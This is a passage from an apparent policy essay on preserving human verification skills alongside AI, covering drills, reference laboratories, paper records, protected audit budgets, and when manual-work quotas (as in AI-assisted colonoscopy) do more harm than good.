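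**Regular drills without AI.** In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund "flight simulators for work" in fields such as cybersecurity and infrastructure. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found their hand-flying rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A drill at the utility should therefore include a hidden fault for staff to diagnose, as well as practice with the pumps. If two people ran each of the utility's 12 treatment works by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months, the drills would take 768 staff hours a year.

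**Reference laboratories.** Catalini and colleagues want public money for certified datasets and shared registers of failures, because each company has little reason to pay for information that helps its competitors. The best evidence for independent measurement comes from the Gujarat audit experiment, which cost an estimated $1,300 per plant but did not test shared registers of failures. A laboratory can also lose its skills, so its customers should sometimes send it samples whose strength they already know.

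**Mandatory paper or offline records.** In 2018 the US National Academies recommended human-readable paper ballots for all US elections. The best evidence for paper comes from election audits, and it applies only to records that people fill in or check themselves. At the utility, five minutes of handwritten readings a day at each works would take 365 hours a year. Catalini and colleagues prefer cryptographic records, which are harder than paper to alter without being noticed but need software to check.

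**Protected budgets.** Catalini and colleagues would treat the means of verification as a public good, and Lukyanov's model gives a reason to guarantee a minimum level of auditing. He compares two systems with the same average audit rate, one of which raises the constrained inspector's rate from 10% to 10.6% and lowers the functioning inspector's maximum from 70% to 40%. Over two periods, this reduces the expected loss to society from 12.96 to 12.94, a very small gain from a very small rise in the minimum. The prices that went uncollected in October 2025 are stronger evidence for protected budgets, since funding that could not lapse would have kept the collectors at work. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that would mean guaranteeing roughly $700 million a year. But dropping three cities from its price collection hardly affected the national inflation rate, so protecting every existing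 measurement could waste money.

### When manual quotas waste effort

AI measurement can be better than the human work it replaces. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more growths of a usually harmless kind, and nobody yet knows whether the extra detection saves lives. Automation can also make reporting more honest, as it did for air monitoring in China.

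A quota of manual work can harm people. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the detection rate of the less experienced doctors by 7.6 percentage points. If those doctors did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, they would miss polyps in about eight more patients. AI made no clear difference for the experienced doctors, so unaided practice would probably do their patients little harm, and it makes no sense to set the same quota for both groups.

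Staff can often practise without giving up the AI's help. At the utility, a technician could judge a record or take a reading before she sees the AI's answer, then compare the two. The work still gets a second check, and her errors show whether she needs more practice. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the software marks the video as the doctor watches.

The utility should also test technicians' measuring skills instead of counting their hours of manual work. Every three months, someone outside the operation could give each technician a few bottles of known chlorine strength and a probe with a hidden fault. Technicians who measure the bottles correctly and find the fault don't need a larger quota. If nobody can find the fault, the utility should arrange more training before it relies on the technicians' checks.
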